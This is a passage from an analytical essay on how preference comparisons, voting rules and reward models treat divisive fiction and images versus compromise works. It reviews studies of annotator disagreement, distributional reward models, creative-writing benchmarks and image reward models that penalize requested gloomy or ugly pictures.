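We can score each story by the number of rivals it beats for the average reader. Every reader prefers the compromise to the $k$ ordinary drafts and to the other group's favorite, so it beats $k+1$ rivals. The farce beats all $k+2$ rivals for its own group and none for the other, so with equal groups it averages $(k+2)/2$, as does the bleak story. With no ordinary drafts, all three stories tie at 1. Adding just one puts the compromise ahead, 2 to 1.5.

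If a share $q$ of readers belongs to the farce group, the farce beats $q(k+2)$ rivals on average. The compromise wins as long as $q$ is below $(k+1)/(k+2)$. That threshold is two thirds of readers with one ordinary draft and about 91% with nine.

The table shows the case of 60% farce readers, 40% readers of bleak fiction and one ordinary draft.

| Story | Rivals beaten, average reader | Rivals beaten by majority vote |
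|---|---|---|
| Farce | 1.8 | 3 |
| Compromise | 2.0 | 2 |
| Ordinary draft | 1.0 | 1 |
| Bleak story | 1.2 | 0 |

The last column shows what happens when developers replace split answers with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such labels ranks works by the number of majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. The farce then wins because 60% of readers prefer it to everything else. Adding ordinary drafts does not change that. The bleak story drops from third place to last, behind a draft that nobody is enthusiastic about. A step that looks like data cleaning therefore changes which story the generator learns to write, from the compromise to the larger group's favorite.

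A compromise can also win under the Copeland rule. *Selecting a voting method* (Saari, 2022) describes 100 voters ranking five actors. Everyone ranks Smith second, and the other four get 40, 29, 21 and 10 first-place votes. Smith beats each of them head-to-head by at least 60 votes to 40, so he wins under both rules although he is nobody's favorite. Majority labels favor a divisive work over a compromise only if more than half of readers prefer it.

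Adding near-copies of either work can also change which one comes out ahead, even though readers' tastes stay the same. In the 60/40 example, each further ordinary draft adds 1 to the compromise's total and 0.6 to the farce's. But an extra farce almost identical to the first adds 0.5 to the farce's total, since readers have no reason to prefer either copy, and only 0.4 to the compromise's. With three such copies added, each farce beats an average of 3.3 of its six rivals and the compromise beats 3.2. Adding three copies of the compromise instead also puts the farce ahead, by 3.6 to 3.5, because 60% of readers prefer the farce to each copy.

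This matters for language models because the drafts being compared usually come from a model, and Halpern and colleagues note that a model's outputs tend to cluster around a few modes. A pool of drafts may therefore contain many versions of essentially the same answer. If the starting model mostly writes competent, forgettable stories, a story scores well when everyone finds it a little better than those. If the model already writes mostly the compromise, a rival's score depends mainly on how many readers prefer it to the compromise.

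Shirali and colleagues give an example with three answers and two equally common types of user. One type values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest mean. DPO ranks it above the first answer when the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but below the first when the third makes up 4%.

They then checked how often this could happen with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys and their estimates of how strongly each political group favored each answer. Changing how often the alternatives appear could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136. For half of the questions with unstable rankings, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking.

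In the question about electric vehicles, "not at all likely" had the highest average. When all alternatives were sampled equally, the Borda winner was the next answer up, although every political group ranked it only second or third. A compromise therefore won on real survey data, but the figures again depend on a formula for strength of preference, and a modest change in the sampling moved the compromise out of first place.

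Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy for duplicates, a method by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that weights each draft by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so that drafts in a crowded region count for less. If the four farces above shared the weight of one story, the compromise would win again. But someone has to decide which stories count as close, and two stories about unsent letters may have nearly the same plot but differ greatly in quality.

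### Is it a fault to favor broad consent?

Halpern and colleagues cite a 2010 book by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki for the old charge that the Borda rule favors bland options. The underlying objection is that rankings record opinion poorly. In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki argue that one voter may think highly of a candidate whom another thinks very little of, though both rank that candidate second, and that it makes no sense to count the two votes alike. For fiction, this would mean that a reader who loved both the bleak story and the compromise gives the compromise as much credit as a reader who merely disliked it less than the rest.

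Another objection is that adding a competitor can reorder the others. At the 1997 European figure skating championships, the judging rule turned the judges' marks into rankings before combining them. Before the last skater performed, Zagorodniuk was second and Candeloro third. After the last skater finished sixth, the two swapped places.

Balinski and Laraki propose that voters grade each candidate on a common scale of words or marks, with a majority determining each candidate's grade. The grades restore some of the information that comparisons lose about how strongly people prefer one option. But this would not necessarily help readers of bleak fiction. In *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, Balinski and Laraki (2017) claim it is a merit of their method that it agrees with majority rule on pairs of polarized candidates, so the larger group would win for a pair such as the farce and the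 bleak story.

Saari, a mathematician who studies voting rules, defends the Borda count. In his example, 15 people choose a drink. Six rank milk first, wine second and beer third. Five rank them in the opposite order, and four rank wine first, beer second and milk third. Milk wins if people vote only for their favorite, and beer wins a runoff between the two leaders. Wine wins under the Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, with 19 points to 14 for beer and 12 for milk. Wine has the fewest first places, but a majority prefers it to each of the others, and nobody ranks it last.

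Saari sees an advantage in the dependence on other candidates that troubles Balinski and Laraki. In his example, 30 voters hold a series of two-way votes and elect a candidate whom all of them rank below three others, because each vote ignores the candidates outside that pair. The Borda count avoids this by adding up the two-way votes across all pairs. Saari also argues that it is the only rule awarding points by rank that draws a divided group's proposals toward an acceptable compromise, citing Emerson's experiments with such groups.

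Both sides therefore agree that the Borda count finds broadly acceptable options. They disagree about whether this is good, which depends on what the group is choosing. Fifteen people who have to share one drink, or live under one official, have good reason to avoid an option that five or six of them would hate, but readers of fiction don't have to read the same story. Saari's argument about information is also weaker here because he takes the list of candidates as given, while in preference tuning the list depends on what the starting model wrote and which drafts the developer kept.

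### When comparisons do rank by the mean

Comparisons and average ratings sometimes favor the same work. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rank works in the same order if every work divides readers equally. More exactly, each reader's departure from a work's mean rating must be drawn independently from the same distribution for every work, and that distribution must not be too unusual. A story with a higher mean than another is then at least as likely to beat any third story, because both have the same spread around their means. This assumption is reasonable when readers differ mainly through carelessness or mood, but it fails for a pool with both compromise and divisive works, because readers disagree much more about the divisive ones.

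Comparisons also give results closer to average ratings when readers choose less decisively. The percentile calculation assumes the most extreme case, in which a reader always picks the story he or she likes better. If each reader instead follows the Bradley-Terry formula, a reader who likes one story slightly more will choose it only slightly more than half the time. For small differences in value, $\sigma(t)$ is close to the straight line $\tfrac{1}{2} + t/4$, so the win rate across readers depends almost only on the mean difference. The curve flattens for large differences. A reader who values one story 3 points above another picks it about 95% of the time, so widening the gap to 10 points can add at most the remaining 5%.

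In Shirali and colleagues' example of short, medium and long summaries, the medium summary has the lowest mean but the highest Borda score. The size of its lead depends on how users choose. If they always pick the summary they like better, two thirds of them pick the medium one over the short one. If they choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, only 50.3% do. The medium summary still wins, but a finite sample of comparisons could easily miss so small a lead.

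The theorem assumes that the reward model can give every story any score. A real reward model has to score all stories with one set of parameters, so changing one story's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one answer above another even though every reader prefers the second. Borda scores therefore describe what the training objective aims at, which an actual reward model may miss for reasons unrelated to compromise.

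### What comparisons cannot reveal

Mean ratings generally can't be calculated from comparisons, even with unlimited data. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues needs only two stories, a bleak one and a compromise that everyone values at 0. In one population, half the readers value the bleak story at +3 and half at −1, so its mean is +1. In another, half value it at +1 and half at −3, so its mean is −1. Half the readers prefer the bleak story in both populations, so the comparison records are identical. Any method that uses them to rank the stories correctly by mean for one population therefore ranks them wrongly for the other. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to readers who choose with some randomness, for any continuous formula linking values to choices.

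This is consistent with the earlier result that adding a constant to one group's values does not change the order of the average values. That result applies when we know each group's choices, but here the choices are anonymous.

The worst-case loss is large. Halpern and colleagues report bounds for readers who value each story between 0 and 1 and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, where $\eta$ measures how consistently they pick the story they prefer. When $\eta$ is large, the best story's mean value in some populations is about $\eta$ times that of the Borda winner. No method that uses a single anonymous comparison from each reader can guarantee a ratio below about half of $\eta$. These bounds come from populations constructed to be as bad as possible, so they don't show how much readers of stories typically lose.

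Shirali and colleagues show that when we know who made each choice, two comparisons by the same person are enough to estimate how much readers vary in their preference between two works. They use this estimate to correct DPO toward the mean. A stronger method collects a choice from one reader of every type on each pair and keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. Suppose group A prefers the bleak story to the compromise by 3 points, group B prefers the compromise by 1 point, and one reader from each group chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula. The chance that both choose the bleak story is 26%, and the chance that both choose the compromise is 3.5%. The ratio is $e^{3-1}$, or about 7.4. Its logarithm, 2, is the sum of the two groups' preferences for the bleak story, and half of that is the average. In this example, the method discards about 70% of the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove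 that, with more than three types, any loss function that trains the generator directly and is guaranteed to find the right answer must discard every pair on which the types disagree.

One experiment tested the effect of pooling anonymous comparisons on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length answers. A standard reward model matched the true average's ranking in 89.6% of test cases, and one trained on unanimous labels matched it in 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. Pooling therefore produced errors that better labels could correct, but the standard reward model still agreed with the average in most cases.

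Response times may allow a developer to recover readers' mean preference without knowing who the readers are. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for either option and decides when the total reaches a threshold. A stronger preference moves the total faster, so the person decides sooner. If we ignore the times, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

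Their method gives very fast choices large weights and slow ones weights close to zero. If the threshold is known, the weighted average of the choices is an unbiased estimate of the average preference, even if each reader makes only one choice. The method estimates the threshold from the response times. In the example of the two populations above, readers who value the bleak story at +3 would decide faster than those who value it at −1, and the weighted average would show that the bleak story has the higher mean.

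Echenique and colleagues tested this on simulated choices, where the standard method's error stopped shrinking as data grew but their method's error kept falling. They also used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. With 5,000 choices, the similarity between the estimated and target preferences (where 1 is a perfect match) was about 0.998 for their method and 0.993 to 0.994 for the standard one. Both are very close to 1, so the real data offer only modest support.

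Fiction would be a harder test of the method. It assumes that all readers have the same threshold, but a careful reader may take longer to choose than a hasty one with the same tastes. An extended version of the model allows for time spent taking in the options, but with a pair of 2,000-word stories, readers would spend most of the recorded time reading rather than deciding between them. Standard preference datasets also do not record response times.

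### Finding divisive works from comparisons

Even a developer who can't recover the means may be able to find out which works divide readers. One even split could reflect either disagreement or indifference, but a developer can distinguish them by looking at many comparisons. If readers are indifferent between two good stories, both will reliably beat weak drafts. In the artificial pool above, the story at 0.9 wins about half its comparisons against good and bad rivals alike, a pattern that a single score can't produce.

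Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning to detect this. Instead of one score, the model gives each work a range of possible values, for example a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The predicted probability that $a$ beats $b$ is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ pulls all of a work's predicted win rates toward 50%, so training raises $s$ for works that behave like the story at 0.9. On the artificial pool, the method correctly found high variance in the stories above 0.8.

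For a whole dataset, the method also gives $r^2$, the share of the variation in value that comes from differences between works. The rest comes from factors missing from the model's data, such as who was judging. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on chatbot responses, where some labels marked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. One version of the method gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop shows that the method detected the conflict without data on which standard each label followed.

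For stories, a low $r^2$ would be a sign that one score hides a lot of disagreement, but it would not show the cause. Variance increases both when readers disagree with each other and when the same reader changes their mind from one day to the next, so a developer would need repeated judgments from the same people to tell the two causes apart.

How a developer uses the variance also matters. In the chatbot test, Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by a value near the bottom of each distribution, which penalizes responses that the two standards disagree about. With one version of their method, the model preferred a harmful response to a safe one in 13% of cases, compared with 25% for a standard model. Applied to fiction, the same rule would push the generator further toward compromise works, because a story that half its readers hate would have a very low value near the bottom of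 its distribution. To protect divisive stories, a developer would instead have to reward high variance, after checking that it comes from differences in taste.

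## How much do readers disagree about writing, and what do reward models do with it?

Groups A and B and their opinions of the house story are invented. Real preference data seldom sort raters into groups. A few people judge each pair, and they may disagree because their tastes differ, because one of them was careless, or because they understood the prompt differently.

### How often judges disagree

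*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured disagreement in two datasets of chatbot answers. The published versions gave one pooled verdict per pair of answers, so the researchers released each judge's verdict. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated both answers from 1 to 5 in about 12,000 pairs. Judges split on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, counting a pair as split if judges favored different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. The original HelpSteer2 release had left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

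Three of the researchers then sorted samples of the split pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Judges most often disagreed about length, which played a part in 38% of the split pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Errors that some judges missed or minded less played a part in 14% and 24%, and aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%. In one pair split by taste, both responses were good nonsense poems answering a request for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and the judges liked different ones.

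Multiplying these rates shows that judges split over aesthetic taste on about 5% of all pairs in each dataset. Most of the requests were not for fiction, so the rate for stories alone is probably higher. Still, most disagreement in general chat data is about the length or layout of answers, and a model could learn a compromise on those without writing blander fiction.

### Telling taste from carelessness

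The most direct way to separate taste from chance is to ask the same reader twice. Suppose readers divide equally between the bleak story and the farce, and each chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with a two-point preference for their group's story. Each reader then picks that story 88% of the time. Two readers drawn at random agree 50% of the time, but a reader who sees the same pair again a month later makes the same choice 79% of the time. If everyone were tossing coins, both figures would be 50%. The wider the gap between readers' agreement with themselves and their agreement with one another, the more of the disagreement is taste. Readers who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are, so the second judgment has to come late enough for them to forget.

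Collecting many judgments of the same pair of stories shows how evenly readers divide, but three judgments are too few. If readers are split 50/50, three judges will vote two to one 75% of the time, and they will also do so 27% of the time when 90% of readers prefer the same story. With twelve judges, each story gets at least four votes 85% of the time if readers are split 50/50, and less than 3% of the time if 90% prefer the same one. Even with many judges, an even vote may come from readers who have no preference.

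A developer who knows who made each choice can look for clusters of readers with similar tastes. People who prefer the bleak story to the farce should also prefer other bleak stories to other farces, so their choices on one pair should predict their choices on the next. That would not happen if they were choosing at random.

### Two profiles of fiction reader

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for clusters of this kind among readers of short fiction. They pooled five public datasets in which 101 people had judged 1,471 human and machine texts, and measured 17 features of each text, including sentence length, range of vocabulary, spread of topics and variation in mood. For each reader, they trained a classifier to predict from the differences in these features which of two texts that reader had rated higher. They then sorted the readers into two clusters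 by how heavily each classifier relied on each feature.

One cluster consists mainly of lay readers. Their classifiers rely more on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading, and the texts they favored tended to have long, elaborate sentences made of simple words. The other cluster consists mainly of critics and professional writers. Their classifiers rely more on variety of topics, rhythm, rhetorical devices and mood, and the texts they favored were less cheerful and their mood changed more. Creative writing students fell into both clusters.

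Marco and colleagues use these profiles to explain why studies of machine-written fiction contradict one another. The table shows how often readers preferred the machine's text in four of the datasets.

| Readers | Human texts | Machine texts | Machine text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses of about 80 words from public databases | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
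| 10 creative writing students | Five stories from one comic prompt | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| 6 critics, editors and teachers | Film synopses by the fiction writer Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | 12 stories from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

Both the readers and the texts differ from row to row. The business students compared a small model with database synopses, and the critics compared chatbots with professionals. Some of the business students also saw each text labeled as written by a human or a machine, which lowered their ratings of the machine's texts. Nobody in one row read the texts in another, so the figures cannot show how much of the difference comes from the readers.

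The feature weights have the same weakness. GPT-4's synopses had an average mood score of 0.78, where 0 is neutral, while Pron's averaged 0.05 and varied much more. A classifier that has learned only that a critic prefers Pron to GPT-4 will rely on mood, because mood best separates the two, even if the critic preferred Pron for some other reason, such as his plots. The better evidence for differences in taste is that creative writing students who read stories from the same prompt fell into different clusters. But only ten students took part, each judged 13 stories, and only two rated any one story.

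Experts may agree more than this suggests. The creative writing students reached a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.27 for the judges in MultiPref and 0.39 for those in HelpSteer2. But the stories the students judged came from models of very uneven quality, and readers with opposite tastes can agree that an incoherent story is bad.

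### What reward models do with a split vote

In theory, a Bradley-Terry model gives two stories equal scores when readers divide evenly between them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on pairs held out of the training data, with reward models trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every judge's choice. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher.

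| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority's choice | MultiPref, every choice | HelpSteer2, majority's choice | HelpSteer2, every choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most judges called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Judges split | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Judges split, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

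On MultiPref, the model trained on the majority's choices was as confident in one answer when judges split as when they agreed. The model trained on every choice was less confident, but it also treated the two kinds of pair almost alike. It gave its favored answer a probability of 0.66 on split pairs, which is reasonable because the right figure is 0.50 for a two-to-two vote and 0.75 for a three-to-one vote. But it gave only 0.67 on pairs where nobody dissented, which is too low.

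When a reward model gives one answer a 0.80 probability of being preferred over another, it scores that answer about 1.4 points higher. If the starting model writes the two answers equally often, a generator that exactly optimizes the training objective with $\beta = 0.2$ writes the favored one 99.9% of the time. Training the reward model on every choice reduces the difference to about 0.7 points, but the generator still writes the favored answer 97% of the time.

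For the house story, this would mean that a reward model usually scores either the bleak story or the farce higher, even if readers are evenly divided. Which one scores higher depends on whatever else the model has learned. The generator would then concentrate on that divisive work, so its stories would be alike but not bland. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the models score one answer above the other instead of giving both a middling score.

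They also tested distributional preference learning, a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues that gives each work a range of values. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen pair that split the judges as more divisive than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing would score 0.50. Standard reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The original distributional method scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but it was worse at predicting which answer judges preferred. A new version that also learned from ties and from the strength of each preference scored 0.62 and 0.58 with no loss of accuracy. So a model can learn something about which works divide people, but it still misses most of the disagreement.

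Language models used as judges have a similar fault. On MultiPref, one such judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner slightly less often when people disagreed (57%) than when they agreed (65%). This affects fiction directly, because a language model picked the winner in about half of the pairs that Xia and colleagues used to train their story reward model.

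### Several acceptable answers

In a comparison, one answer has to lose even if the reader would be happy with both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people accept as many answers as they liked. Twenty Malaysian participants considered 107 prompts on contested local matters, such as whether a private company should use Malay. Language models wrote three answers to each prompt, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Keeping only the most accepted answer would discard the other acceptable ones.

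This result is weaker than it looks because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each of them had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The 79% therefore reflects how readily participants accepted answers rather than agreement on several particular ones. Chua and colleagues also report that all three participants accepted at least two of the same answers on 21.5% of prompts, but random marking would give about 18%.

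Their objection to keeping a single winner is still partly valid, but the loss happens later than they suggest. A reward model fitted to acceptance rates would score an answer that two out of three participants accepted at 0.67, and a unanimously accepted one at 1.00. The generator would then mostly discard the lower-scoring answer. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting odds, it would write the unanimous answer 97% of the time, although most people would have accepted either.

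### Creative writing against merely competent writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can identify the better of two pieces when people agree on which it is and the usual clues are gone. Twenty language models wrote responses to creative prompts in English and Chinese, and a filter removed those with serious errors of grammar or fact. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and publishable, 2 competent but predictable, and 1 formulaic. The researchers then paired responses to the same prompt, avoiding large differences in length, to produce 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

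Four standard reward models picked the better piece 52.7% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before judging averaged about 65%. The best of them reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, but the other two scored between 50% and 63%, so reasoning alone does not explain the best result. Fourteen general language models acting as judges, several of which also reason first, averaged 53.9%.

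The 52.7% average is not very reliable. Two of the four standard models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, and without those two rows the average rises to 54.7%. One of these two models comes from a project on mathematical reasoning, so there is little reason to expect it to judge poems well. Another model, RM-Mistral-7B, reached 62.6% on the English pairs, far more than chance would produce with 1,200 pairs. Ying and colleagues also stress how much each model's accuracy varies by genre, but some of that variation is noise. The scores for Chinese poetry are consistent with a set of only about eleven pairs, where one pair changes the result by nine points.

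This benchmark is close to a direct test of blandness, because the losing piece in a typical English pair is the competent but predictable one. A reward model that preferred bland writing would be right much less than half the time. The standard models were right about half the time, so they seem mostly unable to detect creativity rather than biased against it. The best reasoning model scored 81.8%, which shows that a model can learn the preferences these annotators shared.

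The benchmark does not show what its annotators disagreed about, because its selection rules favor agreement. At least two of three annotators had to prefer the same response, and that response had to score at least one point higher. The first rule can exclude a pair only if an annotator calls a tie, since three people choosing between two pieces always produce a majority. The second can exclude pairs that divide readers. Suppose two annotators give a bleak story 3 and one gives it 0, while all three give a compromise 2. Both stories average 2, so if the gap applies to averages, the benchmark leaves out this pair, even though comparing a divisive work with a compromise would test the claim.

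### Labels from votes

Online votes supply many more judgments than hired annotators can. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs from a Reddit forum where people post stories in answer to a prompt. In each pair, the story with more upvotes is the winner. To reduce noise, they required at least ten upvotes per story and a gap of at least 25% between the two. They also required the winner to be the later post, so that its lead could not come from being visible for longer. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until it won half the time.

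An upvote total does not measure how much people liked a story. Whether this helps a compromise depends on how much people have to like a story before they upvote it. Suppose 1,000 people, half from each taste group, read both the bleak story and the compromise. If they upvote anything they find decent, the compromise gets 1,000 votes and the bleak story gets 500. If they upvote only what they love, the bleak story still gets 500 and the compromise gets almost none.

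The stories that won on Reddit do not look especially inoffensive. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humor, while many losers felt dry. They also used a small neural network to identify features that separate winners from losers, and found that dark or ironic dialogue and stories that comment on their own telling made a win more likely. Other results fit the claim that votes favor inoffensive work: warm scenes of family life made a win more likely, and vivid descriptions of pain, illness or death made it slightly less likely. None of these tendencies is strong, since a simple model using all such features picked the winner only 61% of the time.

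The best reward model trained on this data predicted the Reddit winner 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general language model. But it scored only 47% to 67% on five other collections of writing preferences, many of them comparisons between edited drafts of machine-written text. Reddit readers' preferences are evidently not universal, though some of the drop must come from the change in the kind of text.

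Fein and colleagues also had two GPT models write many stories for each of 40 prompts. They used their reward model to find the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt and showed both to 10 to 13 readers. Readers preferred the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. That average could mean that readers were nearly indifferent on every pair, or that they strongly preferred the higher-scoring story on some pairs and the lower-scoring one on others. It could also mean that the higher-scoring stories appealed to one kind of reader and not another. With ten or more votes on each pair, the vote counts could distinguish strong agreement from near-even splits, but only repeat judgments or the readers' other choices could distinguish indifference from differences in taste.

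Xia and colleagues relied more on models to build their benchmark, StoryRMB, which tests whether a reward model can pick the best story in each of 1,133 sets of four. Language models wrote all four stories in 624 of the sets, and four other language models scored them. When the scorers' rankings broadly agreed, as they did in 394 of these sets, Xia and colleagues ordered the stories by average score and had people check the order. If a checker could not decide, the models' order stood. People ranked the stories themselves in the other 230 sets.

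The remaining sets each contain one human story and three machine stories. The researchers assumed that the human story was the best and asked annotators only to confirm it. They dropped 91 of the original 600 sets because the annotators were unsure, leaving 509. The human story is therefore the right answer in every set that has one.

Existing reward models did much worse on the sets with a human story, and Xia and colleagues conclude that they tend to favor machine-written fiction. One language-model scoring method picked the labeled winner in 94% of the all-machine sets and in 54% of the sets with a human story. The 94% partly reflects agreement among language models, whose votes decided many of those labels. But some standard reward models did worse than guessing overall, which a bias would explain but random error would not. One of them, QRM, picked the winner only 14.9% of the time,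 when guessing would give 25%. A model that never picked the human story and guessed in the other sets would score about 14%.

Training on human stories does not automatically remove a reward model's bias toward machine prose. When Xia and colleagues first trained a reward model to prefer raw human stories over machine stories, it scored below 30%. They suspect that it had learned superficial signs of human writing instead of quality. Pairing more similar texts helped them reach 75%. A bias toward machine prose could reinforce a generator's own habits even if all readers had the same taste, so it is not evidence that pooling different tastes is at fault.

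### Which conditions for a compromise the data support

People often disagree about written answers, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that disagreement to preference rather than error. The case that readers differ is weaker for fiction, because the clearest evidence of separate reader profiles comes from people who read different texts.

The response pairs from Ying and colleagues also show a sign of the ceiling effect. The median winning response has the top score of 3, while the median losing response has 2 in English and 1 in Chinese, both above the minimum of 0. Annotators who gave two responses a 3 had no way to show that they liked one more. A scale used this way cuts off more enthusiasm than disgust, which favors compromise work when developers average the ratings. But the researchers selected these pairs for high-scoring winners, so ratings of an ordinary batch of drafts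 might not cluster at the top in the same way.

None of these datasets shows how much each taste group likes the compromise compared with its own favorite, which is the condition that matters most. Testing it would take ratings of both the divisive works and the compromise by the same people, with a record of who gave each rating. An upvote total does not show whether the same people liked two stories, and a majority label does not show who was in the minority. Marco and colleagues used datasets that do identify readers, but they rescaled each reader's scores to run from 0 to 1. Although that suits their purpose, it makes one reader's mild favorite look the same as a story another reader adored.

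A compromise can win on Borda score because it reliably beats ordinary drafts. But each comparison in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 has only two answers, so it can pair the bleak story with the farce and include no compromise.

The study by Chua and colleagues has the most suitable design, although it does not concern fiction. The same people judged all three answers to a prompt. The researchers intended one answer to agree with a position, one to disagree and one to balance the two. In several of their published examples, the balancing answer comes third. Participants accepted the third answers least often, at 60%, compared with 66% and 69% for the other two. This is a weak test because the models' answers did not always take the intended positions, but it gives no sign that the middle position was the most widely accepted.

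## How do image reward models score pictures that most people find ugly, sad or strange?

The text datasets rarely pair a divisive work with a safe one on the same subject. Researchers can make such pairs with image generators by requesting the same scene twice, once plainly and once blurred, gloomy or badly composed. When the user's prompt requests the gloomy version, a reward model that takes the prompt into account should score that picture higher than the plain one.

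### Asking for an ugly picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested this with 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. For each caption, they sampled two to four of twelve visual qualities, such as lighting, color and emotion, and had a language model rewrite the caption to ask for the bad end of each quality. A caption about a train might become a request for a dark, fragmented picture of a train. Each generator made one picture from each version of the caption. A vision-language model then judged which picture better fit the rewritten caption, and its judgments agreed well with those of human raters (kappa = 0.80).

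The table shows the average scores that HPSv3, a widely used image reward model, gave to both pictures. HPSv3 scored both against the plain caption, so a generator that followed the user's request should show a large drop in score.

| Generator | Aim of its tuning | Plain prompt | Ugly prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Probably some general appeal | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | General appeal and matching the prompt | 13.9 | 12.8 |
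| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | One team's own taste | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| SDXL | Base model | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | General appeal | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | Following prompts | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | General appeal | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | Not public | 12.1 | 2.7 |

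DanceFlux hardly changed its pictures when asked for ugly ones. The results still scored higher than the ordinary pictures from Flux Dev, Flux Krea and Nano Banana. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the ugly prompt fitted that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. Because the less heavily tuned models did much better, Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to the tuning rather than the difficulty of the prompts.

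The pattern has exceptions. Playground's score fell as far as that of SDXL, the base model used for comparison, although Playground still followed the prompts significantly less often. Tuning Stable Diffusion on PickScore, another reward model, made its ugly pictures prettier but did not significantly reduce how often they fitted the prompt better than the ordinary ones.

### The requested picture against the pretty one

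Guo and colleagues then gave each reward model the ugly prompt and both pictures, and compared its choice with the vision-language model's verdict, leaving out ties. In a separate test, they edited only the expression in a picture of a happy face to make it angry, fearful or sad, then checked whether a reward model scored the edited face higher when the prompt described that emotion. The table shows how often each model made the right choice.

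| Model | Ugly prompts | Angry face | Fearful face | Sad face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, which matches images to text and has no preference training | 97% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv2 (version 2.1 for the ugly prompts) | 57% | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| HPSv3 | 38% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

The published figures imply that the requested picture was the right answer in nearly every pair of the first test. HPSv3 therefore scored the conventional picture higher about six times in ten, even though the prompt asked for the other one. BLIP's success suggests the prompts were not too hard to understand, since BLIP is an older and simpler model.

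Guo and colleagues' claim that reward models do very poorly on this task is too broad. HPSv3 did very poorly and HPSv2.1 did poorly, but PickScore chose correctly 85% of the time, the same as GPT-5-Chat, a general model they included for comparison.

Generators show the same bias in faces. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts, inserted one of four emotions into each, and had BLIP score how clearly the resulting face showed that emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces and 0.27 for angry ones, while Flux Krea scored 0.60 and 0.65.

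### Real paintings and photographs

HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI images typically reach 10 to 15. The painting's anguish probably explains little of the gap, because its score is close to the average for paintings. Guo and colleagues scored about 10,000 paintings from a dataset called LAPIS, and the average was 5.86, which would put real art tenth of twelve on HPSv3's own ranking of image generators. Their conference poster lists an even lower score, 1.73, for Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*, a sunlit scene of bathers by the sea. HPSv3 seems to give low scores to paintings, or at least to anything far from a polished photograph, whether or not the subject is upsetting.

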